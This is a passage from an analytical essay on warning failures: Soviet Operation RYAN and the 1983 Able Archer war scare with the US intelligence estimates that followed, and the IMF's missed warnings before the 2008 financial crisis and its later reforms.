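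The index may have been a rather good measure of the balance of power. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, describes an estimate that the KGB prepared in early 1981 with a computer program developed several years earlier. The estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War, which turned out to be right. The board's own evidence also supports this view of the index. American simulations intended to approximate VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives.

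The vulnerability was real, but it did not mean that danger was imminent. Fischer calls the 1981 assessment "more of a long-range forecast than a storm warning", yet the Politburo responded much as if the danger were immediate. Readers of the Doomsday Clock can make the same mistake, but the Politburo's was more dangerous because it commanded nuclear forces.

### The search for signs of attack

The alert took the form of Operation RYAN, a worldwide effort by Soviet spies to find signs of a coming attack. (Sources use RYAN, RYaN and VRYAN for both the spying and the computer work. This section uses VRYAN only for the index.) The operation's main sponsor was Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who became Soviet leader in November 1982. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published two of his secret speeches from 1981. In them he told KGB officers that their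 objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", including preparations for a nuclear strike.

In February 1983, headquarters sent its London office a list of things to watch, including wartime evacuation plans for government leaders, the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. The National Security Archive considers many of these very poor indicators, though activity at missile depots might have been a good one. London had to report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new.

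Blood drives are common in peacetime, so one is only weak evidence that war is coming. A list with enough items of this kind will always produce a few positive results. The London office reported a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the office sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise it had read about in a British newspaper. KGB field reports usually did not name their specific sources, so a newspaper story could look like an agent's report. The London officers who worked on these reports did not believe an attack was near, but they had learned what kind of reports headquarters wanted.

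The board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' anxiety led to more reports, which made them more anxious. RYAN could produce only false alarms, because the United States was not preparing to attack. It may also have added to the danger, depending on how much the leaders believed it. The board thinks reliance on the computer model was probably a major factor in their fear, partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers and might trust a number. But it concedes the extent of VRYAN's influence on the Politburo "is not clear".

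If they did believe it, false alarms were very dangerous. Soviet military writers held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, and in Soviet exercises, Soviet forces regularly preempted a NATO strike. The argument for keeping a nuclear barometer permanently on alarm fails when the people who receive the warning may respond by starting the war.

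Miles disputes that RYAN had much influence in 1983, because in his view it barely existed then. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the project had yet to be taken. The services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a burdensome waste of time.

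This is hard to reconcile with a model whose monthly reports had been going out since around 1979. One account may concern an older index of the balance of power, and the other a newer system for detecting preparations for an attack. Miles's documents are mostly about detection, so they don't show what the Politburo made of a score of 45. But the board's evidence for that score is largely redacted, while other historians can consult the documents Miles cites.

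### The American estimates

The US intelligence agencies had nothing comparable when Able Archer began. Signs of Soviet alarm had been accumulating since the early 1980s, but the agencies' first national estimate to consider whether Moscow feared an American first strike came in May 1984, six months after the exercise. That was too late to help the officers who ran Able Archer, who had received no guidance on what unusual Soviet behavior might mean.

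Soviet forces behaved unusually in many ways. According to the board, Soviet air units in the area suspended nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Soviets also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. American analysts did not learn the extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed part of it and recommended against raising American readiness in response. The board considers this the right decision, but says he made it on instinct and without adequate information.

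In the May estimate, the agencies wrote that they "strongly" believed Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation" with the United States. They argued that Soviet forces as a whole had not gone on alert, that each unusual action had a military or political purpose that was enough to explain it, and that the talk of war was propaganda against the new missiles. They also argued that Moscow, by limiting the alert to selected air units, had shown that it didn't think a NATO attack was possible.

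These arguments are reasonable, but the last one is weaker than it looks. The agencies did not specify what precautions they would expect from a government that feared an attack. Some intelligence officials later told the board that the Soviets might have been improving their defenses quietly, to avoid provoking the attack they feared. The board also found that when analysts had no information about a unit, they assumed it had not raised its readiness. In the estimate itself, the agencies admitted that they had inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind and, deep in the text, that a genuine Soviet worry about attack was "conceivable".

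In June, CIA director William Casey sent President Ronald Reagan a memorandum with a different interpretation, prepared by his warning staff. Its best argument was that the Soviets had done more than make speeches. They had kept army trucks away from the harvest, converted tractor plants to make tanks and delayed troop rotations. A government that only wanted to frighten Western voters had less reason to take such disruptive steps. Reagan found the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, was less convinced, finding it difficult to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack because he knew how preposterous the idea was.

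McFarlane's reaction is a good example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary shares one's own view of the world. In 1983 American analysts assumed that Moscow could see the United States was harmless, just as in 1962 they had assumed that Moscow would share their view that putting missiles in Cuba was reckless.

McFarlane asked for another estimate, and in August the agencies repeated their judgment in almost the same words. They acknowledged extraordinary Soviet activity over the previous six months but attributed it to long-evolving plans. The national intelligence officer for warning, whose job was to watch for signs of war, objected that the draft was too categorical. The rules did not allow him to comment in the estimate, so he sent the drafter a memorandum. Readers of the August estimate, like readers of the one on Cuba, did not learn from it that a senior official involved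 in it had disagreed.

Later assessments conflicted. In 1985 the agencies doubted that Moscow had meant its secret intelligence directives to reach the West, which weakened the theory that the directives were propaganda too. A 1987 estimate again played down the leaders' fear. A 1988 estimate accepted the reports about VRYAN, but in a tightly restricted annex that few people saw.

The board thought the 1984 estimates were mistaken, but it objected more to how the agencies had made them. The agencies had defended a single strong conclusion by explaining away the facts that did not fit, and they had not told policymakers what would follow if the conclusion was wrong.

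### Comparative risk assessment

The board's remedy was to give policymakers a small number of possible explanations, each with two weights. One is the rough probability that the explanation is correct. The other is the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The board called this "comparative risk assessment" and suggested three explanations for the war scare. It did not fill in the weights, so the figures below are purely illustrative:

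| Explanation of Soviet behavior | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda to stop the Western military buildup | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A Kremlin power struggle and a search for someone to blame | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Genuine fear of an American first strike | 15% | 100 | 15.0 |

If the Americans mistook Soviet propaganda for fear, they might tone down an exercise unnecessarily. Mistaking fear for propaganda would be far worse, because they might hold a provocative exercise and set off the Soviet warning system. An agency that reported only the most likely explanation would report propaganda. But when each explanation is weighted by both its probability and the harm from missing it, genuine fear accounts for about 93% of the total expected harm, even though its probability is less than one in six.

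The calculation becomes more useful if it includes the drawbacks of a precaution, which the board left out. Suppose that a quieter exercise would lose 2 units of training value but halve the danger if the Soviets were genuinely afraid. The expected benefit is 0.15 × 50, or 7.5 units, so the precaution is worthwhile. It would remain worthwhile at any probability of genuine fear above 4% (2/50). Analysts would then only have to judge whether the probability was above 4%, not settle what Soviet leaders believed. Agencies with so little information about the Kremlin could hardly have been sure that it was not.

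A weakness of the method is that a large enough cost will rank any catastrophe first, however unlikely it is. If the cost in the third row were 10,000, a probability of one in a thousand would still give a product of 10, far more than in the other two rows. Used carelessly, the method would raise the kind of false alarms Sherman Kent feared. The board limited it to questions of grave importance to national survival, which reduces this risk a little. Comparing each danger with the cost of a specific precaution reduces it more.

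Precautions can also do harm if the more likely explanation is true. Some American officials suspected that Britain's Foreign Office, which took the war scare seriously, was using it to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles. If the scare was propaganda, softening would have rewarded it. A full version of the table would need a column for this harm.

The board acknowledged that the agencies had included alternative scenarios in both 1984 estimates, especially the first. But a president who reads that something is "conceivable" can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 30%, or what to do about it.

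### Did Able Archer come near war?

All this would matter less if the agencies were right. The story that the world came close to war in November 1983 relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was also a British agent and defected in 1985. He remembered Moscow sending an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. Miles notes that no such telegram has been found in the archives and thinks Gordievsky probably misinterpreted unfounded rumors that KGB officers had passed on.

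Miles also cites evidence from Soviet allies. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and wrote that the escalation to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, but it discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after Able Archer, which makes it difficult to believe that its members had just considered launching a nuclear war.

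Some of Miles's other arguments are weaker. He thinks Petrov's superiors would have challenged Petrov if they had expected an attack. But he also observes, in a footnote, that the episode shows how little confidence Soviet officials had in their own technology. Officials who distrusted their satellites might have ignored an alarm even if they feared an attack.

Miles also argues that the Soviets lifted their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the simulated use of nuclear weapons, which would be strange if they feared a real strike. According to the board, flights were suspended until 10 November and the alert was over by the 11th. One of Miles's sources for the earlier date is an article by Gordon Barrass. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) reprints a letter correcting the date Barrass gave for the start of the exercise.

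The National Security Archive argues from Soviet documents that the fear was genuine. Shortly after the exercise, the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, warned in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for war. That could have been propaganda, but a confidential military journal made the same point in February 1984. But the Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. It argues that there was a heightened risk of war by miscalculation, a more modest claim than the popular story.

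The witness testimony creates problems for both sides. The National Security Archive cites General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces for his account of nuclear forces on combat alert, while Miles cites Yesin's recollection that commanders knew Able Archer was only an exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev insisted in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but according to the board, he called it "imminent" in 1984. Miles cites an interview with McFarlane for the claim that Reagan and other leaders stayed out of Able Archer to reassure Moscow, yet McFarlane told the board that he did not remember hearing anything about the exercise.

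Andropov's own view was ambiguous. In 1981 he told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Miles quotes this as evidence that Andropov understood the limits of American intentions, but in the National Security Archive's version of the conversation, Andropov's next sentence is "Maybe I am wrong."

Fischer's 1997 position still seems closest to the evidence. He judged the Soviet fears largely genuine, but thought the superpowers were not in a crisis anywhere that was likely to escalate to full-scale nuclear war. On that view, the 1984 estimates were less wrong than the board believed. The agencies were probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack at any moment. But they were too quick to treat years of expensive preparations and secret orders as ordinary planning and propaganda, and were more confident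 than their information justified. Miles goes further and thinks the new evidence bears out the May estimate. If so, the agencies reached a correct conclusion by a poor method.

Torigian's review of Miles's work, *Article Review 1024* (2021), largely agrees with him about Able Archer. Torigian suggests that the Petrov incident may reveal more about the stability of the nuclear standoff, since Able Archer hardly tested that stability, being a routine exercise that Soviet observers understood. He also points out that the belief in a war scare helped lead Reagan to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to reassure them. The first national estimate on the question came six months later.

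## The financial crisis of 2008: what the International Monetary Fund told its members

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors governments and lends to those in trouble. Between 2004 and 2007, as the worst financial crisis since the 1930s was building in the United States and Europe, it told its members that the outlook was excellent and that large banks were sound. In the foreword to its 2011 evaluation, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office wrote that warning members about risks was arguably the most important purpose of the IMF's monitoring, and concluded that the IMF had fallen short.

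The crisis began with American mortgages. Lenders had bundled home loans, including "subprime" loans to borrowers with weak credit, into securities and sold them to banks and investors in many countries. House prices peaked in mid-2006, and defaults rose. By August 2007 banks were finding it hard to borrow from one another. On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and credit froze around the world. Because this crisis actually happened, historians don't have to estimate how close it came, as they do for 1962 and 1983.

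### What the IMF published

The Fund had four main instruments:

- The *World Economic Outlook*, which appears twice a year, forecasts growth and discusses what could upset the forecast.
- The *Global Financial Stability Report*, also twice-yearly, examines weaknesses in banks and markets.
- In country consultations, IMF economists visit a member, question its officials and write a report. The Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments, then discusses it.
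- The Vulnerability Exercise, which began in 2001, is an internal rating of how exposed individual countries are to a crisis. Before 2009 it covered only emerging markets, meaning middle-income countries that borrow on international markets.

Lamdany and Wagner led the 2011 evaluation. Its full text collects what the Fund's staff and managers were telling members at each stage:

| Date | Reading | Where the IMF gave it |
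|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | Growth prospects "among the rosiest" in a decade; global finance in a "sweet spot" | Outlook; Stability Report |
| September 2004 | "Hard to see" where threats to the financial system could come from in the short term | Stability Report |
| April 2006 | World economy in an "extraordinary purple patch" | Outlook |
| April 2007 | World growth "will continue to be strong"; economic risks lower than in September 2006 | Outlook |
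| April 2007 | "Underlying financial risks have shifted", but the foundations of stability are "strong" | Stability Report |
| August 2007 | Global outlook "very favorable" | Public statement by IMF managers |
| October 2007 | Financial turmoil could "derail" growth | Outlook; Stability Report |
| April 2008 | Financial losses could reach $1 trillion | Stability Report |
| July 2008 | "Risks of a financial tail event have eased" | Confidential Board session |

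The Fund staff's tone changed in October 2007, after trouble had started in lending between banks, but they still believed that large institutions could withstand the most severe stress. Their best warning came in April 2008, when they wrote that some large institutions might be insolvent and estimated the losses. Senior officials in some advanced economies called the estimate alarmist. The warning came five months before Lehman failed, too late to reform banking but early enough to prepare for a large bankruptcy. By July, though, the staff were telling the Board that the risk of an extreme event was falling, and that summer the Fund's managers said publicly that "the worst news are behind us".

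The Outlook is mainly a growth forecast, and its economists correctly predicted strong growth for most of this period. But an economy can grow quickly while its banks become fragile, and years of steady growth encouraged the staff to think the banks were safe.

### How the risks got lost

The Stability Report had identified many of the right dangers. In 2005 it called a shortage of liquidity (ready cash and willing buyers) a major "blind spot" that could amplify a fall in prices. It also said that complacency was historically the most important risk in good times, and that new kinds of security were moving credit risk from banks to other firms. But it rarely estimated how much damage these dangers could do, and it put its warnings beneath assurances that the system was "strong and resilient".

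In April 2006, the World Economic Outlook and the Global Financial Stability Report both acknowledged that unconventional home loans, such as those that were interest-only at first, were taking a growing share of the American market. But the Fund's staff reasoned that a housing slowdown would probably have little effect on finance, because few homeowners had defaulted in the past and securitization had spread the risk. That same year, a team of the Fund's own financial experts pointed out that lenders had only a limited default history for the newer loans, that banks in several countries were heavily exposed to housing, and that nobody really knew where the risks had ended up, so losses could spread from one institution to another. According to Lamdany and Wagner, the Fund did not follow this up.

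Governments were unlikely to find such points themselves. Officials complained to the evaluators of a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization", and many admitted to reading only the executive summaries. In a survey of the IMF departments responsible for individual countries, almost half of the economists who responded said they seldom or never used the Stability Report. A finance ministry was therefore likely to depend on an optimistic summary or on a visiting IMF team that might not have read the report.

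The Fund's confidential Board sessions dealt largely with growth, inflation, oil prices and trade imbalances, and as late as July 2007 the staff used one to raise their growth forecast. The sessions therefore don't support the idea that the Fund was frank in private while reassuring the public to avoid a panic.

Some insiders objected. In spring 2005 an Executive Director told colleagues that the staff were describing "the calm before the storm". Most staff reviewers, many Board members and the Fund's managers were unconvinced by the 2006 Stability Report's argument that financial innovation had made banks more resilient. But reviewers from other departments usually saw drafts too late to change much. Outside readers got a more confident document than the internal discussion justified, as happened with the intelligence estimates of 1962 and 1984.

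The IMF was even more optimistic in its consultations with individual countries. In 2007 the team covering the United States wrote that the main banks were "in a sound financial position, and systemic risks appear low". Its first analysis of subprime lending appeared that July, more than six months after the problems had surfaced. IMF economists also held up the American and British systems as models. They told Germany that its banks were not profitable enough and needed more innovation, and noted that conservative Canadian banks earned lower returns than American ones. In February 2007 an internal task force on how to analyze financial systems chose the 2006 report on the United States as an example of best practice. A senior IMF official later admitted that the high profits of American and British banks had been a warning sign.

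This was worse than giving no warning, because the Fund was telling some governments that their caution was the problem. If it had said nothing, those governments could still have relied on their own caution.

### Rajan's warning

The most striking internal warning came from Raghuram Rajan, the Fund's chief economist, at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. His argument went roughly as follows:

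1. Financial firms increasingly rewarded people for taking risks, and low interest rates strengthened the temptation.
2. This could push the prices of assets away from their underlying value.
3. Meanwhile, firms other than banks were managing more of the world's savings, and trade in credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's failure to pay, was growing exponentially.
4. If confidence failed in these conditions, banks might stop lending to one another and set off a full-blown liquidity crisis.

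Banks became reluctant to lend to one another two years later, and the full crisis followed a year after that. Rajan had described the mechanism and had asked for closer supervision and for central banks to watch for shortages of cash. The Fund put the speech on its website, and he repeated the argument in its magazine. Yet his argument did not influence the staff's work program or the two main reports.

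The reason staff most often gave the evaluators was that colleagues thought the danger improbable because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. Others said colleagues resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial questions, which they considered their own responsibility. Colleagues who thought the danger improbable missed the point of the speech, since Rajan himself had described a "low probability but highly costly downturn". With the Fund's later estimate of $1 trillion in losses, even a 5% chance would have meant an expected loss of $50 billion, which surely justified some follow-up work.

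Rajan was speaking in a personal capacity, and his success, like John McCone's over Cuba, is one correct prediction by one official. It doesn't show that chief economists are good at predicting crises. But his colleagues could have checked each step of his argument without trusting his instincts.

### The American refusal, and whether it mattered

Since 1999 the IMF and the World Bank had offered countries a detailed, voluntary examination called the Financial Sector Assessment Program. The Fund repeatedly asked the United States to take part between 2004 and 2007, and the American authorities declined each time.

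The evaluators call this regrettable, but they are rightly cautious about what an assessment would have found. In a follow-up assessment of Britain in February 2006, the assessors noted the growth of subprime lending and British banks' reliance on borrowing from markets instead of depositors, but still judged the banking system "one of the strongest among advanced economies". A few months later, assessors called the outlook for Ireland's financial system "positive". The assessors of Switzerland did better, raising concerns in May 2007 about the heavy borrowing and foreign exposure of the country's two largest banks. But the Fund played down the danger to the system as a whole in its main report on Switzerland that year.

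Stress tests, the standard tool, also had limits. They estimate whether banks would survive a bad scenario, but the assessors often chose mild scenarios, partly because governments were sensitive about severe ones. The tests also typically left out second-round effects, such as one bank's forced sales lowering the value of other banks' holdings. IMF staff conceded in 2009 that their usual approach might not have identified the subprime problem. An assessment of the United States would probably have listed sensible concerns but reached a reassuring overall conclusion. The American refusal to be assessed mattered more as a precedent, because the country whose financial system posed the greatest danger to others was free to decline.

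### Iceland

That excuse does not apply to Iceland, where the danger was clear from simple arithmetic. The banking sector grew from about 100% of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000%. At that size, a 5% loss on the banks' assets would equal about half of annual output, so the government could not rescue the banks on its own.

In their 2007 consultation with Iceland, IMF economists noted the size of the banks but did not consider it an urgent problem, and worried more that the economy was overheating. They called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" and thought the banks "well-placed to withstand significant credit and market shocks". A member of the Executive Board disagreed, saying that the country was in effect operating like a hedge fund by borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. Investment banks also had doubts. After the consultation, the Fund went about six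 months without a mission chief to lead its Iceland team.

In August 2008 the Fund issued two documents on Iceland. The financial assessment reported that stress tests suggested a resilient system, while the consultation report described unusually large uncertainty and warned of possible "severe financial strain". An official could have cited them to justify either panic or calm. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October.

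### The crash that the IMF did expect

The Fund did warn loudly and repeatedly about one danger. The United States was importing far more than it exported, and foreigners financed the difference by buying American assets. IMF economists feared that these investors would suddenly stop buying, causing the dollar to plunge, American interest rates to jump and the world to fall into recession.

The world did fall into recession, but investors treated the dollar as a refuge and global interest rates hit new lows. The Fund was wrong about how the downturn would come about, though its warning might count as correct if judged only on whether a global downturn followed. This error affected its advice. It urged smaller American budget deficits, a more flexible Chinese currency and more domestic spending in oil-producing countries, none of which would have made banks hold more capital against mortgage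 losses.

The trade imbalances played some part in the crisis. Foreign money helped keep American interest rates low, and low rates encouraged investors to buy riskier assets. In 2006 one IMF department found that the American external deficit closely followed the gap between households' saving and investment, and had little correlation with the federal budget. That finding gave the Fund reason to look at home buyers and their lenders, but it went on recommending cuts to the budget deficit.

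Concern about the dollar also took up the IMF's attention. When its assessors of national financial systems considered a global shock at all, the scenario was a collapse of the dollar. In June 2007 the Board adopted rules that put more emphasis on whether exchange rates were out of line, and the resulting arguments seriously delayed several country consultations. In Latvia, IMF staff had been warning clearly about the banks and had drawn up contingency plans, but the dispute over the exchange rate damaged relations with the government just before the crisis.

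### The Vulnerability Exercise

The same institution had a much better record with poorer countries. After the crises of the 1990s in Asia and elsewhere, its economists had learned to look for weaknesses in emerging markets, and the Vulnerability Exercise made this routine. Robinson (2014), in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, a background paper for a later evaluation, explains the method as it stood by then:

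1. From past balance-of-payments crises, the staff derive a danger threshold for each of 28 indicators. For the current account deficit, broadly the excess of a country's foreign spending over its foreign income, the threshold is 2.5% of annual output.
2. A country scores 1 on an indicator if it is past the threshold, and 0 if not.
3. Each indicator's weight is 100 minus the sum of two percentages, its past misses and its past false alarms. An indicator with 30% misses and 40% false alarms gets 30. One with 20% of each gets 60 and therefore counts twice as much.
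4. The weighted scores produce a rating, which the economists responsible for the country review and can change.

The staff revised this method in 2007, 2011 and 2014, so the details may have been different before the crisis. Using data as of September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging market that later requested an IMF program (a loan with policy conditions) as medium or high vulnerability.

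The exercise therefore had no misses, but Lamdany and Wagner do not say how many of the countries rated medium or high never needed help. Without that number, nobody can tell how much skill was involved. If the staff had given those ratings to 80% of countries at random, they would still have had about an 11% chance of catching all of ten future borrowers (0.8¹⁰). "Medium" is also a fairly low threshold. Still, the exercise followed Ghosh and colleagues' recommendation to look for weaknesses without trying to predict the trigger, which in this case was an American bankruptcy.

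The Fund's public message could be unclear even when its internal rating was accurate. Hungary borrowed from the Fund in late 2008, so it must have had one of the two higher ratings in the September 2007 round. Yet the headline of that year's consultation report was that Hungary's short-term risks had "receded".

Some senior staff and Board members proposed adding rich countries to the exercise as early as 2003 or 2004. The evaluators could not establish exactly why the countries weren't added, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list.

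The Fund created a version for advanced economies in 2009, and its staff tested it on earlier data. Given only data from 2006, the new method would have rated Britain, Iceland and the United States at high risk of a crisis the following year. The evaluators acknowledge that the designers, knowing what had happened, could have chosen indicators that would have worked, perhaps without meaning to. The test shows that the relevant data existed in 2006, but not that economists at the time would have chosen those data, or how often the method would have raised false alarms in calmer decades.

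The advanced-economy version has another limitation, at least in the form Robinson describes. It gives a high rating to countries with markedly more warning flags than the group average. Such a rating can show which country is weakest in a given year, but not whether the whole group has become more fragile, as happened before 2008.

### Why the staff missed it

The evaluators offer four main explanations, and admit that their ranking of them is a matter of judgment.

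One explanation is groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its basic assumptions unchallenged. Most IMF economists specialized in national economies, not finance, and they shared a belief that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble. Their main models barely included banks. The economists also rarely cited outsiders who disagreed, such as economists at the Bank for International Settlements.

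Another explanation is intellectual capture. IMF staff were sometimes "in awe of" the large, expert central banks they were supposed to examine, and assumed those banks had better information. The Fund's views on the United States typically matched those of the Federal Reserve, so its monitoring added very little information.

The third is the separation of departments into "silos". Those who studied global markets and those who studied individual countries seldom shared their findings, and nobody was clearly responsible for combining them.

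Political discomfort was the last factor. The evaluators found no overt American pressure to change the Fund's messages, though some other large countries pressed for softer language. Self-censorship appears to have mattered more. Staff said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and one said of the largest shareholders, "you're owned by these governments".

The best evidence for capture and self-censorship is that the Fund treated similar countries differently. The same unit covered Ireland and the United Kingdom, but its economists warned only Ireland about banks' exposure to an overheated property market and did not discuss the same danger with Britain. The staff were also franker with emerging markets than with the United States, but that contrast is less conclusive. Emerging markets' weaknesses were mostly familiar ones, such as large external deficits, while the American problem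 involved new securities and firms outside ordinary banking. The staff may have been franker partly because they understood the familiar dangers better.

The Fund replied when its Board discussed the evaluation on 26 January 2011. The Managing Director called the failure to warn "a humbling fact" and broadly endorsed the recommendations. The staff accepted them too, but disputed parts of the diagnosis. They said that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation", and that the evaluators should have looked harder at how staff had weighed dissenting views against the larger body of mainstream evidence. They also noted that most financial experts had missed the crisis, while the people the evaluators praised for foresight were largely economists with doctorates from American and British universities. They argued, fairly, that hiring more varied staff might be sensible but that this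 episode didn't demonstrate it.

The staff's complaint about missing data is less convincing. They argued that without information on risks outside banks' published accounts, they could not tell whether securitization was spreading risk or concentrating it. If so, they had no basis for assuring members that it was spreading risk. The evaluators add that the staff produced their $1 trillion estimate in April 2008 without access to any more data.

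The evaluators also wanted the Fund to err on the side of emphasizing risks when the stability of the whole system was at stake. The staff feared that economists would then recite risks as a formality, false alarms would multiply, and governments would stop listening. This was a real concern, because officials were already complaining about unprioritized lists of risks. An estimate of each risk's probability and potential damage might have helped them, but a longer list would not have.

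### Did the reforms work?

After 2008 the Fund made its financial assessments mandatory for the 25 most important financial systems, hired more financial specialists and added several new risk exercises. In 2019 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund had "substantially upgraded" its financial monitoring, although the office still described the quality as "uneven" in its *2019 IEO Annual Report*.

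The most novel addition was the Early Warning Exercise, which the Fund set up in 2009 at the request of the G20 group of large economies. Twice a year, the Fund and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, brief finance ministers and central bank governors on unlikely events that would be very damaging. A small team prepares the Fund's part and reports directly to the Fund's second-in-command, outside the usual departmental review. About 80 people attend. The organizers circulate no papers beforehand and nobody keeps minutes, so that ministers can speak freely about subjects that might frighten markets.

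A real test came in 2013. The US Federal Reserve had been buying bonds on a huge scale to hold interest rates down, and much of the cheap money had flowed into emerging markets. In April the Outlook said that if American policy tightened, any rise in emerging markets' borrowing costs would probably be "limited and temporary". At that month's meetings, the Early Warning team told ministers to prepare for volatility and recommended specific precautions. On 22 May, testimony to Congress by the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, sent emerging-market bonds and currencies tumbling in what became known as the "taper tantrum".

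The team had identified the right mechanism, but Robinson considers April "rather late in the day". The Fund had also given its clearest warning to the smallest audience, and ministers often did not brief their officials afterwards. When Robinson asked for examples of the exercise influencing policy, very few officials could give one. One central bank governor had asked his staff to look into a risk, and a finance minister had used an idea in a speech.

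Zettelmeyer (2018), in *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance*, reviewed the presentations from 2013 to 2017 and thought highly of them. The team had warned of long-term stagnation in rich countries as early as 2012, of a Chinese slowdown in October 2013 and of American protectionism in April 2015, in several cases before the Fund's published reports covered the subject. These are only examples of success, and outsiders can't compile a full tally of hits and false alarms because the presentations are secret.

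Zettelmeyer's verdict on the Stability Report was more mixed. He praised its analysis but criticised its coverage. He counted six near-crises between 2013 and 2017, and the report had discussed only one of them in any depth beforehand, a sharp fall in share prices in early 2016. The other five were the taper tantrum, the collapse of commodity prices in 2014 and 2015, Greece's near-exit from the euro, turmoil in Chinese markets and Britain's vote to leave the European Union. He excused some of these omissions but called the failure on commodities "inexcusable", because falling commodity prices are one of the two classic causes of crises in emerging markets.

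The commodity case closely resembles what happened before 2008. The Fund's economists discussed a possible fall in commodity prices in special sections of the 2013 Outlooks but never listed it among the main risks. An internal list of global risks from September 2013, which Robinson reproduces, included a sustained decline in commodity prices with a rating of "low", the year before oil prices collapsed.

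Governments were complaining about too many warnings. "It cries wolf when there are no wolves and misses the bear", one European official said of the Stability Report. Zettelmeyer thinks this unfair and suggests that a better test for excessive warnings is whether the predicted damage follows when a predicted trigger occurs. In 2015 and 2016, foreign capital stopped flowing into emerging markets about as abruptly as it had in 2008 and 2009. Several countries had recessions, but there was no wave of debt crises. The Fund may have exaggerated their weakness, or governments may have prepared better, perhaps on its advice. Zettelmeyer recommends research to find out.

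The Stability Report also tended to warn about an event just after it had happened. Zettelmeyer uses invented numbers to show that this can be rational. Suppose the staff report any risk above 2%, and believe that a certain event has a 1% chance when the true figure is 20%. Because their estimate is too low, they say nothing, and the event happens. If the chance of a repeat is now 5%, they are right to issue a warning, even though the danger has fallen.

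Better estimates depend partly on whether junior economists, who do most of the analysis, feel able to challenge their superiors. In a 2013 survey, 58% of staff in the most senior grades answered favorably when asked whether the Fund's climate allowed employees to challenge traditional ways of doing things, compared with fewer than 20% in the junior professional grades.

In April 2018 the Stability Report began to publish a measure called "growth at risk". It combines interest rates, share prices, credit and other indicators into an index of financial conditions, and uses this index to forecast a range of possible growth rates one, two and three years ahead, including how bad the worst plausible outcomes would be. Zettelmeyer welcomed the measure as a great improvement on the diagram it replaced, whose changes often had no clear explanation, but worried that readers would find it just as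 opaque unless the report explained which indicators were driving its changes. Outsiders can eventually check the calibration of a forecast range, which they can't do with a description like "strong and resilient".

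## Two bodies that named the financial risk: the Bank for International Settlements and the World Economic Forum

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published concerns about debt and house prices for years before 2008. In January 2007, the World Economic Forum ranked a collapse in asset prices as the most damaging of its global risks. Both have a better claim to having anticipated the financial crisis than the IMF, which was reassuring its members at the time. The BIS's claim is much stronger than the Forum's because its economists explained how the damage might happen.

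The BIS, in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. According to its *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), central banks and other authorities had deposited about 6% of the world's official currency reserves with the bank. Its economists write the annual report, which appears each June. From 1995 to 2008 William White, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, headed the economics department and led the preparation of the report, as Fondad's *William (Bill) White* records. Claudio Borio, a researcher in the department, developed much of the theory behind its warnings.

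The BIS was freer than most official bodies to give gloomy assessments. In *The unsustainable has run its course*, the blogger John Q (2008) pointed out that the BIS, unlike a national central bank, has little need to worry about upsetting consumers or provoking politicians. He added that it was usually less optimistic about the economy than other institutions, which is a reason to check its warnings for false alarms.

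### Why low inflation could be dangerous

Borio and White presented their theory in August 2003 at Jackson Hole, where Raghuram Rajan of the IMF gave his own warning two years later. The published version, *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (Borio and White, 2004), starts from the puzzle that banking crises had become more frequent and more severe since the 1980s, often costing countries more than a tenth of annual output. Many people had expected financial stability to follow once central banks beat the high inflation of the 1970s.

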